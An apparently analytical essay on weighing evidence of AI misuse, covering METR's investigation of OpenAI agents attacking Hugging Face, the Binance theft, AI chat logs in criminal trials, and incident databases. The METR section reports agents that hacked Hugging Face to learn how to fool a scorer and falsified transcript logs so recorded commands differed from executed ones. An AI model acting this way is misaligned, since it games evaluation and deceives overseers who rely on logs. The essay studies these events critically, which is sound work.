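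The way the two companies finally connected their cases is a model of corroboration. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins during its own investigation, and had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its records. The provider's and the victim's logs were created separately, yet they matched on details that neither company could have copied from the other. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 includes no such match.

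#### What METR could see

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms of the work unusually openly. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

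They could not search OpenAI's systems and could only ask the company for data. They also could not query the unreleased model behind most of the attack. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how well it had responded.

An investigator in this position depends on the company to hand over the right files, and METR found a good way to test whether it had. On the second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. It drew 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, it could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a bigger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then used a simple search, which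 METR could inspect, to select about 1,200 transcripts, including some METR already had. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and linked another six to a likely author.

METR concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That is slightly more than the sample alone supports, since one miss in a hundred is compatible with a true figure of about 95%. But the method is sound, and investigators of human misuse could use it too. They would need one record that the company has not filtered, such as the message board here, to check the records that the company has filtered.

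Two other weaknesses are harder to fix. The transcripts were too long for people to read more than small parts, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the attackers. In one case, an attacker used stolen login details to submit malicious code under an innocent label, and the AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no sign that the model's analysis was deliberately deceptive, but admits that it might have missed such deception.

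The other weakness is that the logs themselves can be false. The agents had found a way to make a transcript record one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but they show that a log of tool calls can't be assumed to be accurate.

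#### What METR could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It limited METR to thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. On the first page, METR states that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions. This statement is useful because readers learn from the outside party whether the redactions mattered.

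OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would face little or none of that pressure.

#### Two accounts of the motive

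METR and OpenAI both published reports on 26 August, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's. The reports agree on most of what happened but differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face "to obtain test solutions". A week later Fortune (2026), writing about Hugging Face's own investigation, also described them as looking for answers. METR found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong route. They went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Forlini (2026) calls the attack an elaborate cover-up.

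OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that most agents already had the correct flag and kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer, but it still names looking up solutions online as "a primary driver". The two explanations are partly compatible, because a genuine solution would also have satisfied the scorer the agents imagined. METR's explanation, which focuses on the scorer, has better support because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no genuine solution.

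OpenAI's and METR's accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR had transcripts with false entries. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only attempts to rewrite old entries, which METR never saw succeed. OpenAI could resolve the discrepancy by clarifying its statement.

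OpenAI's first explanation, that its agents were looking up answers, sounds milder than saying they were hiding evidence of cheating. OpenAI may have reached that explanation honestly, because on 21 July it had known of its agents' role for only a day. But without METR, the explanation might have become permanent. Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR describes the instructions in general terms, and they told agents to use only the intended weakness.

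According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings. Threat reports on human misuse could also benefit from independent review. A reviewer with a few days' access to Anthropic's logs on GTG-1002 could have checked the number of intrusions and the basis for the attribution without naming any victims.

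### The Binance theft and the difference AI made

On or about 29 October 2026, thieves took roughly $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that two days later the FBI announced that North Korea was responsible. The FBI named TraderTraitor, the group that the sanctions monitors blamed for the Bybit theft.

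*FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI also published a list of cryptocurrency addresses where the thieves were keeping the money. Cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum record transfers on a public ledger, so outsiders can follow coins to and from those addresses. The ledger doesn't record who controls an address, so the public has to trust the FBI on that. Binance named the same group (Greig, 2026, *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*), but it had presumably been sharing information with the FBI, so it may not be an independent source.

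#### AI gets the blame early

Claims about AI's role in the Binance theft preceded the evidence. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, published a commentator's warning a day after the theft. On 2 November the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) wrote in a newspaper column that the use of AI was unconfirmed but likely, given that the thieves had beaten one of the world's best-defended exchanges. This is a poor inference, since the sanctions monitors described the Bybit theft without mentioning AI.

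The next day Changpeng Zhao, Binance's founder, said in an interview that AI was making hacking "so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reported that he was "blaming AI" for the breach. In the quoted words, Zhao was talking about hacking in general and did not claim that the thieves had used AI on Binance.

Greig's reports also mention thousands of "seemingly automated" transfers as the thieves laundered the money. Automation isn't evidence of AI either, since a simple script can repeatedly move coins between addresses.

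#### The victim's own tool

Binance's fuller account, which came out in early November, did involve AI, in a different place. The company described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reported it under a headline that makes the tool the cause. ("Vibe coding" means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it.)

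In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argued that the only new thing about the theft was Binance's own AI tool. The other steps needed no AI. In his view, the theft differed from earlier ones because the victim had AI, whether or not the attacker did.

Hijacking a company's AI tool to steal from it is AI misuse, so if Binance's account is right, the theft meets the second claim element and part of the third. The fifth is still unresolved. Segal's argument is about novelty, but a theft can depend as much on an old method as on a new one. If the thieves could only have taken the money through the AI tool, the tool mattered a great deal, even if the interviews were ordinary.

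According to Binance, the tool was a step in the theft, but whether the thieves would have succeeded without it is a separate question. The Bybit theft, which relied on a fake job test, suggests they might have, though Binance may have been better protected against that trick. If the thieves had, as a hypothetical figure, a 60% chance of getting in another way, the tool would have raised the chance of losing $6.3 billion by 40 percentage points. That is a large effect, even though the theft would more likely than not have happened anyway.

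Better evidence would come from the tool's logs, which would show what instructions it received, what it was permitted to do, and which checks a human with the same access would have had to pass. Binance or its supplier should have those logs, but neither would have records of any chatbots the thieves used. If the fake recruiters polished their messages with ChatGPT, only OpenAI could see that, so Binance's silence is not evidence either way.

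### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

AI companies have commercial reasons to make misuse sound impressive. If Claude can do the work of a team of hackers, customers may infer that it can presumably replace a team of programmers too. Anthropic, which sells AI, ends its espionage report by urging security teams to adopt AI for defence. Calling a case the first of its kind also attracts attention, although it can only mean the first that a company noticed and published.

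The same companies also have reasons to understate misuse. A company that publishes a report admits that its safeguards failed for a while, and may face lawsuits, regulation and awkward questions from customers. It can easily withhold the report because in most cases nobody else can read its logs. Unreported cases probably distort the public record more than exaggeration does, since readers who can discount a boastful report have no way to correct for cases they never hear about.

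A hacked company may also want to blame AI, because a sophisticated AI attack sounds harder to prevent than an employee falling for a fake interview. Binance's account is more credible than most on this point because the AI it described was the company's own, which was embarrassing to admit. Security firms and commentators have less conflicted incentives, since frightening stories bring them business.

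As with the Israeli officers' admissions, the statements that hurt the speaker deserve the most trust. Examples are Anthropic's disclosure that Claude made up results and OpenAI's disclosure that its staff saw warning signs in May. In the data-centre report, OpenAI had an obvious interest in linking opponents of data centres to China, because it needs data centres. But it gave the campaign's effect the lowest rating on the scale, which made the link almost useless to the company.

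## AI evidence in criminal cases

Court records are some of the most reliable material on AI misuse because a defence lawyer can challenge the evidence in front of a judge, whereas a company decides what goes into its own threat report. However, court records are this reliable only on the points that the court had to decide. AI use is seldom one of them, because laws against arson, fraud and murder mostly apply in the same way whatever tools the offender used.

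### From police statement to verdict

| Stage | Whose claim it is, and how sure they must be | What it establishes about AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Police statement | Investigators; no fixed standard | Police believe it and may hold records |
| Complaint or indictment | Prosecutors, after showing a judge or grand jury "probable cause" | Some evidence exists, and the defence hasn't answered it yet |
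| Guilty plea | The defendant, who admits the offence | AI use, if the admitted facts include it, though nobody has tested them |
| Guilty verdict | A jury or judge, beyond reasonable doubt | AI use, if the charge couldn't be proved without it |

Probable cause is the American standard for an arrest warrant, roughly equal to the "reasonable grounds to believe" that UN commissions use. A conviction (the last row) doesn't show that the jury accepted everything prosecutors told it about a chatbot, because an American jury normally announces only "guilty" or "not guilty" on each count.

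The evidence of AI use in the Las Vegas Cybertruck case was never tested in court. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks and fuel, which exploded outside the Trump hotel. Six days later police announced that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, and released some of his questions about explosives. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Livelsberger's death ruled out a prosecution, so no defence lawyer examined the record. The claim that he asked the questions is still fairly strong, because OpenAI could check its own logs and didn't dispute it. It is much less clear whether the answers made any difference.

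Guilty pleas settle more, though sometimes not what role the AI played. In October 2024 an English court jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years after he admitted a series of child abuse offences. He had used software with an AI function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. The images were central to those charges, so the AI mattered more than in most cases. But English law has covered fake photographs of this kind since the 1990s and would have applied if he had made them by hand, so the court didn't need to establish how much of the work the software did.

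Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who helped North Korean IT workers get American jobs, pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. She kept the employers' laptops in her house so that the workers seemed to be in the United States, and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison. Her conviction is good evidence that the job scheme existed, but none of her offences requires AI, so the conviction can't corroborate the sanctions monitors' claim that such workers use chatbots and synthetic faces.

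### The Palisades fire

The prosecution of Jonathan Rinderknecht went through nearly every stage. Early on 1 January 2025, a brush fire started on a hillside above Pacific Palisades, in Los Angeles. Firefighters put out the flames, but investigators say it kept smouldering in the roots until strong winds revived it on 7 January. The resulting fire killed 12 people.

ATF's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), from the federal agency that investigates arson, includes a sworn statement by one of its agents. The agent described three uses of ChatGPT:

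- In July 2024 Rinderknecht asked for a "dystopian painting" with a burning forest, a fleeing crowd and rich people laughing behind a wall.
- In November 2024 he told the chatbot that he had burnt a Bible and felt "so liberated".
- At about 12:17 on the night of the fire, while on the phone to the emergency services, he asked whether you are at fault if your cigarettes cause a fire. ChatGPT answered yes and explained.

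None of this ChatGPT use helped anyone start a fire. Rinderknecht asked the cigarette question about five minutes after a camera first recorded the glow. The agent thought he was trying to create evidence of an innocent explanation, because he had also made a three-minute screen recording of himself calling for help and typing the question. If that is right, he used ChatGPT to support a cover story, and a search engine would have worked as well.

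#### How much the prompts prove

The cigarette question is weaker evidence of arson than it looks. If one arsonist in 20 would stage such a question and one careless smoker in five would ask it sincerely, the question quadruples the odds of carelessness relative to arson. It does favor arson over a third possibility, that he had merely come across somebody else's fire, because few people would ask about their own cigarettes without a reason.

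The prosecution's reading therefore depended on ruling out a cigarette by other means. Investigators argued that the weather was wrong for it and that the fire grew too quickly. They also had evidence unconnected with AI:

- Phone data placed him 30 to 40 feet from where the fire began.
- He admitted carrying a lighter up the hill.
- He told a witness that he had first seen the fire from a house party, which the agent considered false.

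The older prompts have a different weakness, because investigators could search months of conversations for anything about fire. Someone who has sent 2,000 prompts, each with a one in 500 chance of mentioning fire, has a 98% chance of having mentioned it at least once. To judge how unusual the painting was, a jury would need to know how many prompts the investigators had read. Jurors heard at trial that he had asked for such scenes repeatedly. Repeated requests are harder to explain by chance, although ten attempts at the same picture are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

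#### Two trials

In May 2026 Judge Anne Hwang barred prosecutors from showing the jury AI-generated images of a burning city (Associated Press, 2026). The defence had called them "very, very prejudicial". Excluding them makes sense because the defendant writes the prompt, but the model supplies much of what makes the picture frightening.

The jury still heard about the prompts. A federal agent testified that Rinderknecht cursed at the chatbot when it told him the scenes were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026).

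The Palisades Fire suspect faced three counts: destroying property by fire, arson affecting property used in interstate commerce, and setting timber on fire, according to City News Service's *Closing arguments expected in arson trial of Palisades Fire suspect* (2026). Prosecutors could prove all three without mentioning AI. The first trial ended in a mistrial in June 2026, with ten of twelve jurors favouring acquittal, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026). A second jury found him guilty of arson in November, according to Scripps News' *Man accused of sparking deadly Palisades Fire found guilty of arson* (2026).

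*Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports a case that does not belong on a list of AI crimes, though anyone building such a list from headlines would probably include it. The conviction establishes that the man set the fire. The chat logs were part of the evidence about his state of mind, as a diary could have been.

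### Proving who typed a prompt

The side offering a chat log as evidence has to authenticate it first. In US federal courts, Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low threshold, requiring only enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what that side claims. The judge doesn't have to be convinced, and the other side can still argue to the jury that the log is false or that somebody else wrote it.

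Lawyers normally have to connect four things:

1. **The account.** Registration and payment details show who opened it, or whose details somebody used.
2. **The device.** A phone or laptop may hold its own copy of the conversation, and an examiner can show whether it was logged in at the time.
3. **The provider's records.** These come from the company's servers, so a user who edits the copy on a phone can't change them. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify such records in writing instead of testifying.
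4. **The person.** Families share accounts, and anyone holding an unlocked phone can type.

The fourth usually needs evidence from outside the log, and the agent supplied much more of that evidence for some of the three Palisades prompts than for others. The evidence for the cigarette question is about as strong as this kind of evidence gets. The screen recording on Rinderknecht's iPhone captured the question alongside his emergency calls, his phone company's data placed the handset on the trail, and video showed only one person using that trail before the fire. Someone else could have typed the question only if Rinderknecht had handed over his phone in the middle of the call.

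The one good piece of evidence that the Bible prompt was his is a message he wrote to a relative two months earlier, saying he had burned his Bible. The relative could in theory have typed the prompt, but that would be strange. The prompt also reads like dictated speech, with false starts and "I don't know". If it was dictated, the provider might have kept a voice recording, which would identify the speaker better than any password.

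For the dystopian painting, the agent's statement gives only the date, the prompt and the resulting image. Investigators may have had more, since the agent warned that the statement was meant to show probable cause and left out other evidence. But a reader in October 2025 couldn't tell whether investigators got the prompt from the phone, from OpenAI or from both.

Authenticating a chat log also doesn't show that its contents are true. A user may be joking, writing fiction or testing what the chatbot will refuse. An authentic log of ChatGPT's "yes" proves that the model gave that answer, but doesn't establish whether a smoker is legally at fault.

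### When the AI's answer is the evidence

Sometimes a party wants the court to rely on what the AI produced. In *Washington v. Puloka*, a state murder case over a 2021 shooting, the defence offered a phone video that its expert had sharpened with AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* notes that the original ten-second clip was already in evidence. The judge refused to admit the enhanced version. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains that the judge looked for acceptance of the software among forensic video analysts and found none, although it was popular with filmmakers. Forensic analysts were the right group to consult, because filmmakers mainly want a convincing picture and care less about where the extra detail came from.

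In *Puloka*, lawyers could question an expert. The harder problem in federal courts is AI output presented without an expert. Under Rule 702, a judge checks that an expert's opinion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. It isn't clear that the rule applies when a police officer who doesn't know how face recognition works runs the software and reports a match, and a lawyer can't cross-examine the software.

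Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close that gap. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes for the federal courts, published a first version in August 2025. Its chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a revised draft. It would cover AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it, and would require the party offering it to:

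- show that the output will help the court, rests on sufficient data and comes from a reliable method reliably applied to the case
- ordinarily bring an expert to explain how the system produced it, although in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough
- give the other side reasonable notice.

Under this draft, a detective who ran the northern brigade commander's voice message through a detector and reported "87% likely AI" would ordinarily need an expert. A prosecutor would not need one to offer a chat log just to show what a user typed, because a prompt isn't a machine's opinion. Most log evidence about AI misuse would therefore fall outside the rule.

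#### For and against

The committee received more than 70 written comments on the first version. Supporters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, argued that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Opponents replied that there was no real problem yet and that the committee should wait to see how the technology develops.

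Many commenters disliked the original phrase "machine-generated evidence". The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that, taken literally, it would cover a computer printout. The revised draft improves on this by referring to "artificial intelligence", but its definition still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards human-defined objectives, which might include a fairly ordinary risk calculator.

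People also disagreed about whether every case needs an expert. Some thought good test results could replace one, and might be better, since even the people who built a modern system may be unable to explain a particular answer. The committee's compromise seems reasonable, because if nobody can explain the output, an expert can still show how the developers trained the system and how often it errs in similar conditions.

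A rule of this kind imposes a cost on defendants. A defendant who wants to use an AI tool to challenge an identification made from a blurred image would need to find and pay an expert. The police would need an expert too, but they have a laboratory.

### When one side says "deepfake"

The committee has also drafted a rule on alleged deepfakes, Rule 901(c), to keep in reserve. It works in two steps:

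1. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree.
2. If they do, the side offering the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

(A sentence in Furman's summary puts the second burden on the party crying fake. The draft rule itself puts it on the party offering the evidence, which is plainly what the committee meant.)

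If prosecutors offered the brigade commander's voice message as evidence, the court wouldn't open an inquiry into its authenticity just because he claimed that his enemies had made it with AI. It might if he had a detector result that supported his claim, or a radio log showing that he was asleep in another town. The prosecution would then need more than an aide who recognised the voice, because a good clone would fool the aide too. An early copy of the message on a soldier's phone would be much stronger evidence.

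The first step, which requires a defendant to find signs of fabrication before the court will look into it, protects genuine evidence from unsupported denials. Without it, a defendant could force a hearing over every video in the case with almost no effort. But the requirement may be hard to meet for someone framed with a high-quality fake. Notice before trial gives the other side time to reply, but it also means the defendant must pay an analyst early.

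The rule wouldn't cover the vaguer suggestion that nobody can trust video any more. Furman's committee thinks judges can already block that suggestion, and cites a 2019 case in which an appeals court upheld a refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily people can fake text messages. The demonstration had no connection to the messages in the case.

#### Why the committee is waiting

Few courts have had to deal with deepfakes. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported having done so. The survey covered nearly 1,000 judges, according to *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026), so the share is about 1.5%.

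That is a fair reason not to rush, but the figure can't measure how many fakes reach court. Judges can report only the fakes that somebody challenged or noticed, so one that fooled everyone would appear in the survey as an ordinary video.

In late 2026 neither Rule 707 nor the deepfake draft was in force. The committee declined in May to recommend Rule 707, and in June the body above it sent both proposals back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether courts need either rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the project revives, Rule 707 could be years away; Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more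 than three years from taking effect. Until a new rule takes effect, judges have to apply the existing rules to AI evidence case by case.

### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario is drafting stricter rules on AI-generated evidence for civil cases. The province's rules committee has sent a draft to the attorney general, and revised text is expected in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

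Under Ontario's proposal, if a party admits that AI produced an exhibit, the court could require details of the system, its training data, the inputs and prompts, and evidence that the output is reliable. If a court finds that an exhibit contains undisclosed AI-generated material, it would presume the exhibit inadmissible. The American draft instead raises the level of proof once a party seriously challenges an exhibit. Ontario's approach gives parties a stronger reason to disclose AI use, but it could also penalize someone who used an AI tool to clean up a genuine recording and didn't think to mention it. That person would presumably have a chance to explain.

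It is difficult to decide whether lawyers should have to disclose their prompts. A prompt's wording can affect the output. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee, gives the example of asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the worker's *lack* of productivity. The second wording invites a worse answer. But a lawyer's prompts may reveal strategy and fall under legal privilege, so the draft leaves disclosure to the judge, who may refuse to admit the output without the prompts. Investigators who use chatbots to summarise evidence should expect to be asked for their prompts too, and have fewer grounds for refusing.

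### What never reaches the record

A search of convictions would include Nelson's case but not Livelsberger's, although the police account of Livelsberger's case describes a more direct use of AI to plan violence. Some suspects are never convicted because they die, flee or live in countries that won't extradite them. Prosecutors also often drop the difficult part of a case when an easier charge carries the same sentence. In a fraud case involving a cloned voice, the cloning may well be harder to prove than the bank transfers.

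*UK trial halts over witness' AI use* (So, 2026) reports on a British trial that stopped after the complainant turned out to have prepared for court with AI-generated documents. A halted trial leaves the accusation unresolved.

Courts seal other details to protect children, informants and ongoing investigations. In abuse-image cases, outsiders can't and shouldn't examine the images, so they have to rely on the judge's or prosecutor's description of what the software did, which may be a single sentence.

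The people who appear in court are also atypical. They tend to have used a commercial chatbot from an account or phone that police could tie to them. People who run open-weight models are probably missing from court records, as they are from threat reports.

When a case ends in a plea, the most useful document is often the agreed statement of facts, in which the defendant accepts a specific account of what happened. If that account includes the use of AI, a researcher can quote it as an admission. If only the press release mentions AI, its use is still an allegation by prosecutors, even though the defendant was convicted.

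## Incident databases, mandatory reports and official counts

The same incident database can contain entries based on a police statement, a threat report, a guilty verdict and a news story quoting one unnamed official. Researchers count these entries, and what the count means depends on the database's inclusion rules.

### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in late 2018, inspired partly by how aviation records accidents. By May 2026 it held 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). A "report" is one source document, such as a news article. An "incident ID" is the editors' short summary of one event, with the reports attached to it. Editors added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1,618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

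Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, set out the current rules. Their governing principle is that the database records publicly documented allegations and doesn't independently judge every factual claim. Editors admit an incident if it passes five questions:

1. **Is there a specific event?** A general risk or trend isn't enough.
2. **Is an AI system identifiable?** The exact model can be unknown, but the source must establish that AI was involved.
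3. **Did the AI help to produce the harm?**
4. **Was anyone harmed, or nearly harmed?** A mere nuisance doesn't count.
5. **Is there enough evidence?** One source is the minimum, and it has to back up the core of the story.

Near harm means that something outside the system prevented the damage. An attempted scam using a cloned voice can qualify if a bank employee stops the customer from sending money. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify.

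The questions cover every element of a claim except who used the AI. Editors can enter a class such as "scammers" when they don't know the name, which is sensible because victims of voice cloning scams rarely learn who called them.

The third question, a but-for test, is whether this specific harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one. The Palisades fire would fail the test, because Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT about cigarettes after the fire had started. The invented drone strike passes if jamming would have stopped a piloted drone, and fails if a pilot would have hit the same truck anyway. The Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion is harder to judge, because an editor would have to guess whether Livelsberger would have built much the same device without ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI said were already available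 online.

The phrase "in substantially the same way" is open to interpretation. A phishing email that a chatbot has polished differs from the clumsy original, but the victim might have clicked on either. A sanctions panel could spend months on the but-for test, but editors have to apply it quickly and from public sources. The guide's workflow for ordinary submissions includes the test in a final "60-second check".

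Incident databases normally exclude material such as benchmark failures, demonstrations of attacks that nobody has carried out, routine outages, and stories that involve AI only because data was used to train it.

#### One adequate source

Editors build each incident on a "baseline" report, and Atherton and McGregor rank the candidates:

1. A primary public document that directly establishes the event, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing or a company's disclosure.
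2. An independent report with clear sourcing and a stable web address.
3. A specialised or local source with facts that nobody else has.
4. A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

Between sources of equal quality, editors prefer the earliest one that isn't behind a paywall.

A minimum of one source is a much lower standard than OHCHR's, which normally asks investigators for two more. It is defensible for an archive of allegations, since a stricter rule would probably exclude most small frauds, whose only public record may be one story in a local paper. However, an incident with one weak source then counts the same as one backed by a court judgment.

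The top rank also mixes documents of very different strength, because the ranking mostly reflects how close a source is to the event rather than how well it proves a claim. A court filing may be a complaint that the defendant hasn't answered yet, and a company may leave embarrassing facts out of its disclosure. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge part of this, warning that primary sources can be authoritative about what an institution did but self-protective about its responsibility.

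An incident with a long list of reports may still be poorly corroborated. Editors are supposed to avoid derivative rewrites, but the submission form has no field for whether one report copied another. A reader who finds eleven reports can't tell without opening them whether they come from eleven sources or one. The editors' workflow also doesn't include asking the accused for a reply, so the database depends on reporters having done it.

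#### When to write "allegedly"

| What the sources show | Preferred wording | A case it would fit |
|---|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" | The 20-second checks on people marked by Lavender |
| An institution admits the event | State the admitted part directly and stay cautious about the rest | The Israeli army's use of Lavender |
| A court or regulator formally finds a violation | State the finding directly and, where useful, name the body | Hugh Nelson's conviction over AI-made abuse images |
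| People dispute whether AI made the item | Attribute the judgement, as in "reportedly identified as AI-generated" | The first audio clip of the Tamil Nadu minister |

If a company settles a lawsuit without admitting anything, editors continue to call the wrongdoing alleged.

The word "reportedly" is imprecise because it covers everything from the accounts of six officers with first-hand experience to the claim of a single anonymous official. US intelligence analysts have a seven-step scale of likelihood for making such distinctions, while editors have only a few roughly interchangeable adverbs.

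Atherton and McGregor require terms such as "state-linked" to follow the source's own evidentiary language, and they say an account's origin, language or themes don't establish state control by themselves. This stops editors from adding their own guesses, but it doesn't test the source's claim. Anthropic called GTG-1002 "Chinese state-sponsored" without hedging and published no evidence for that attribution. OpenAI hedged when it linked the data-centre campaign to China, and it gave its reasons. An editor who followed both companies' wording would therefore describe state involvement more firmly in the Anthropic case, which has less published support.

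When later reporting undermines a central claim, for example because somebody forged a forensic report, editors should pause work on the entry or revise it to show the doubt. If the evidence no longer supports AI involvement, they may reclassify the incident or remove it. This is a good rule that depends on someone noticing the correction, and corrections tend to get less coverage than the original story. (The entry on the Kargu-2 is a useful test of several of these rules.)

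#### What editors can't find out

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews the more than 750 incidents then in the database and describes four recurring difficulties. Three concern the boundaries of an incident: when it began and ended, whether repeated failures of one system are one incident or many, and what to do about harm spread across a whole society.

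In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of tax fraud against families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. Nobody can say exactly when the faulty software entered the process or when the harm stopped. An incident database editor could reasonably record the scandal as one incident or as thousands.

Influence campaigns pose a similar problem because journalists often merge many separate fakes into one story. Editors may now create one entry for a campaign and another for a notable episode within it, and attach the same report to both. This helps people search the database, but anyone who counts the entries will count some harm twice.

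The fourth difficulty is uncertainty about the facts. Some facts are unavailable to outsiders, such as how a company had configured its system, and there are others no one can recover because the logs were destroyed or never kept. No document can fully establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI, because that question is counterfactual. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps, and that editors should record uncertainty openly. Aviation and cybersecurity investigators have worked this way for years.

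The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which researchers apply to the database, labels each technical fact "known" or "potential" and stores the supporting text and the annotator's reasoning. Paeth and colleagues counted only 188 incidents with such labels. Because the taxonomy analyses technical failures, it suits a car that misread a sign much better than a deepfake that worked as its maker intended. Records of deliberate misuse are therefore the least likely to carry a confidence label.

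### Databases that software fills

People edit the AI Incident Database. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries), relies on language models. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups those about the same happening into "events" and passes on the ones that mention AI.
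2. A small language model removes events that look irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the severity, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The same model compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

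The OECD discloses that it doesn't verify the articles. The third step gives copied stories extra weight, because it counts a claim three times when two outlets took it from a third. The fourth step selects articles based on how each outlet ranks in its own country, so it can choose a famous newspaper's rewrite over the report of a local journalist who went to the scene. The AI Incident Database's editors would prefer the local report.

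Timing is a bigger problem for criminal cases. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Rinderknecht's arrest, mistrial and conviction spanned 13 months. If the models classified the chat logs as AI involvement, the monitor could record one fire as three incidents. The monitor also writes its summary when it adds the event, so a correction published the following week wouldn't automatically appear in the summary.

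The OECD's methodology page gives no error rate, and even a small one could make many of the entries false. The models analyse about 1,000 AI events a day, and the page gives two figures for how many are incidents and hazards, around 10 and around 30. Suppose the true number is 10 a day, and the process catches them all but wrongly admits 1% of the other 990 events. It would then add about ten false entries a day, and about half the database would be false. The actual error rate may be much lower. By November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, enough for a useful audit of a few hundred chosen at random.

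#### An audit with ten incidents

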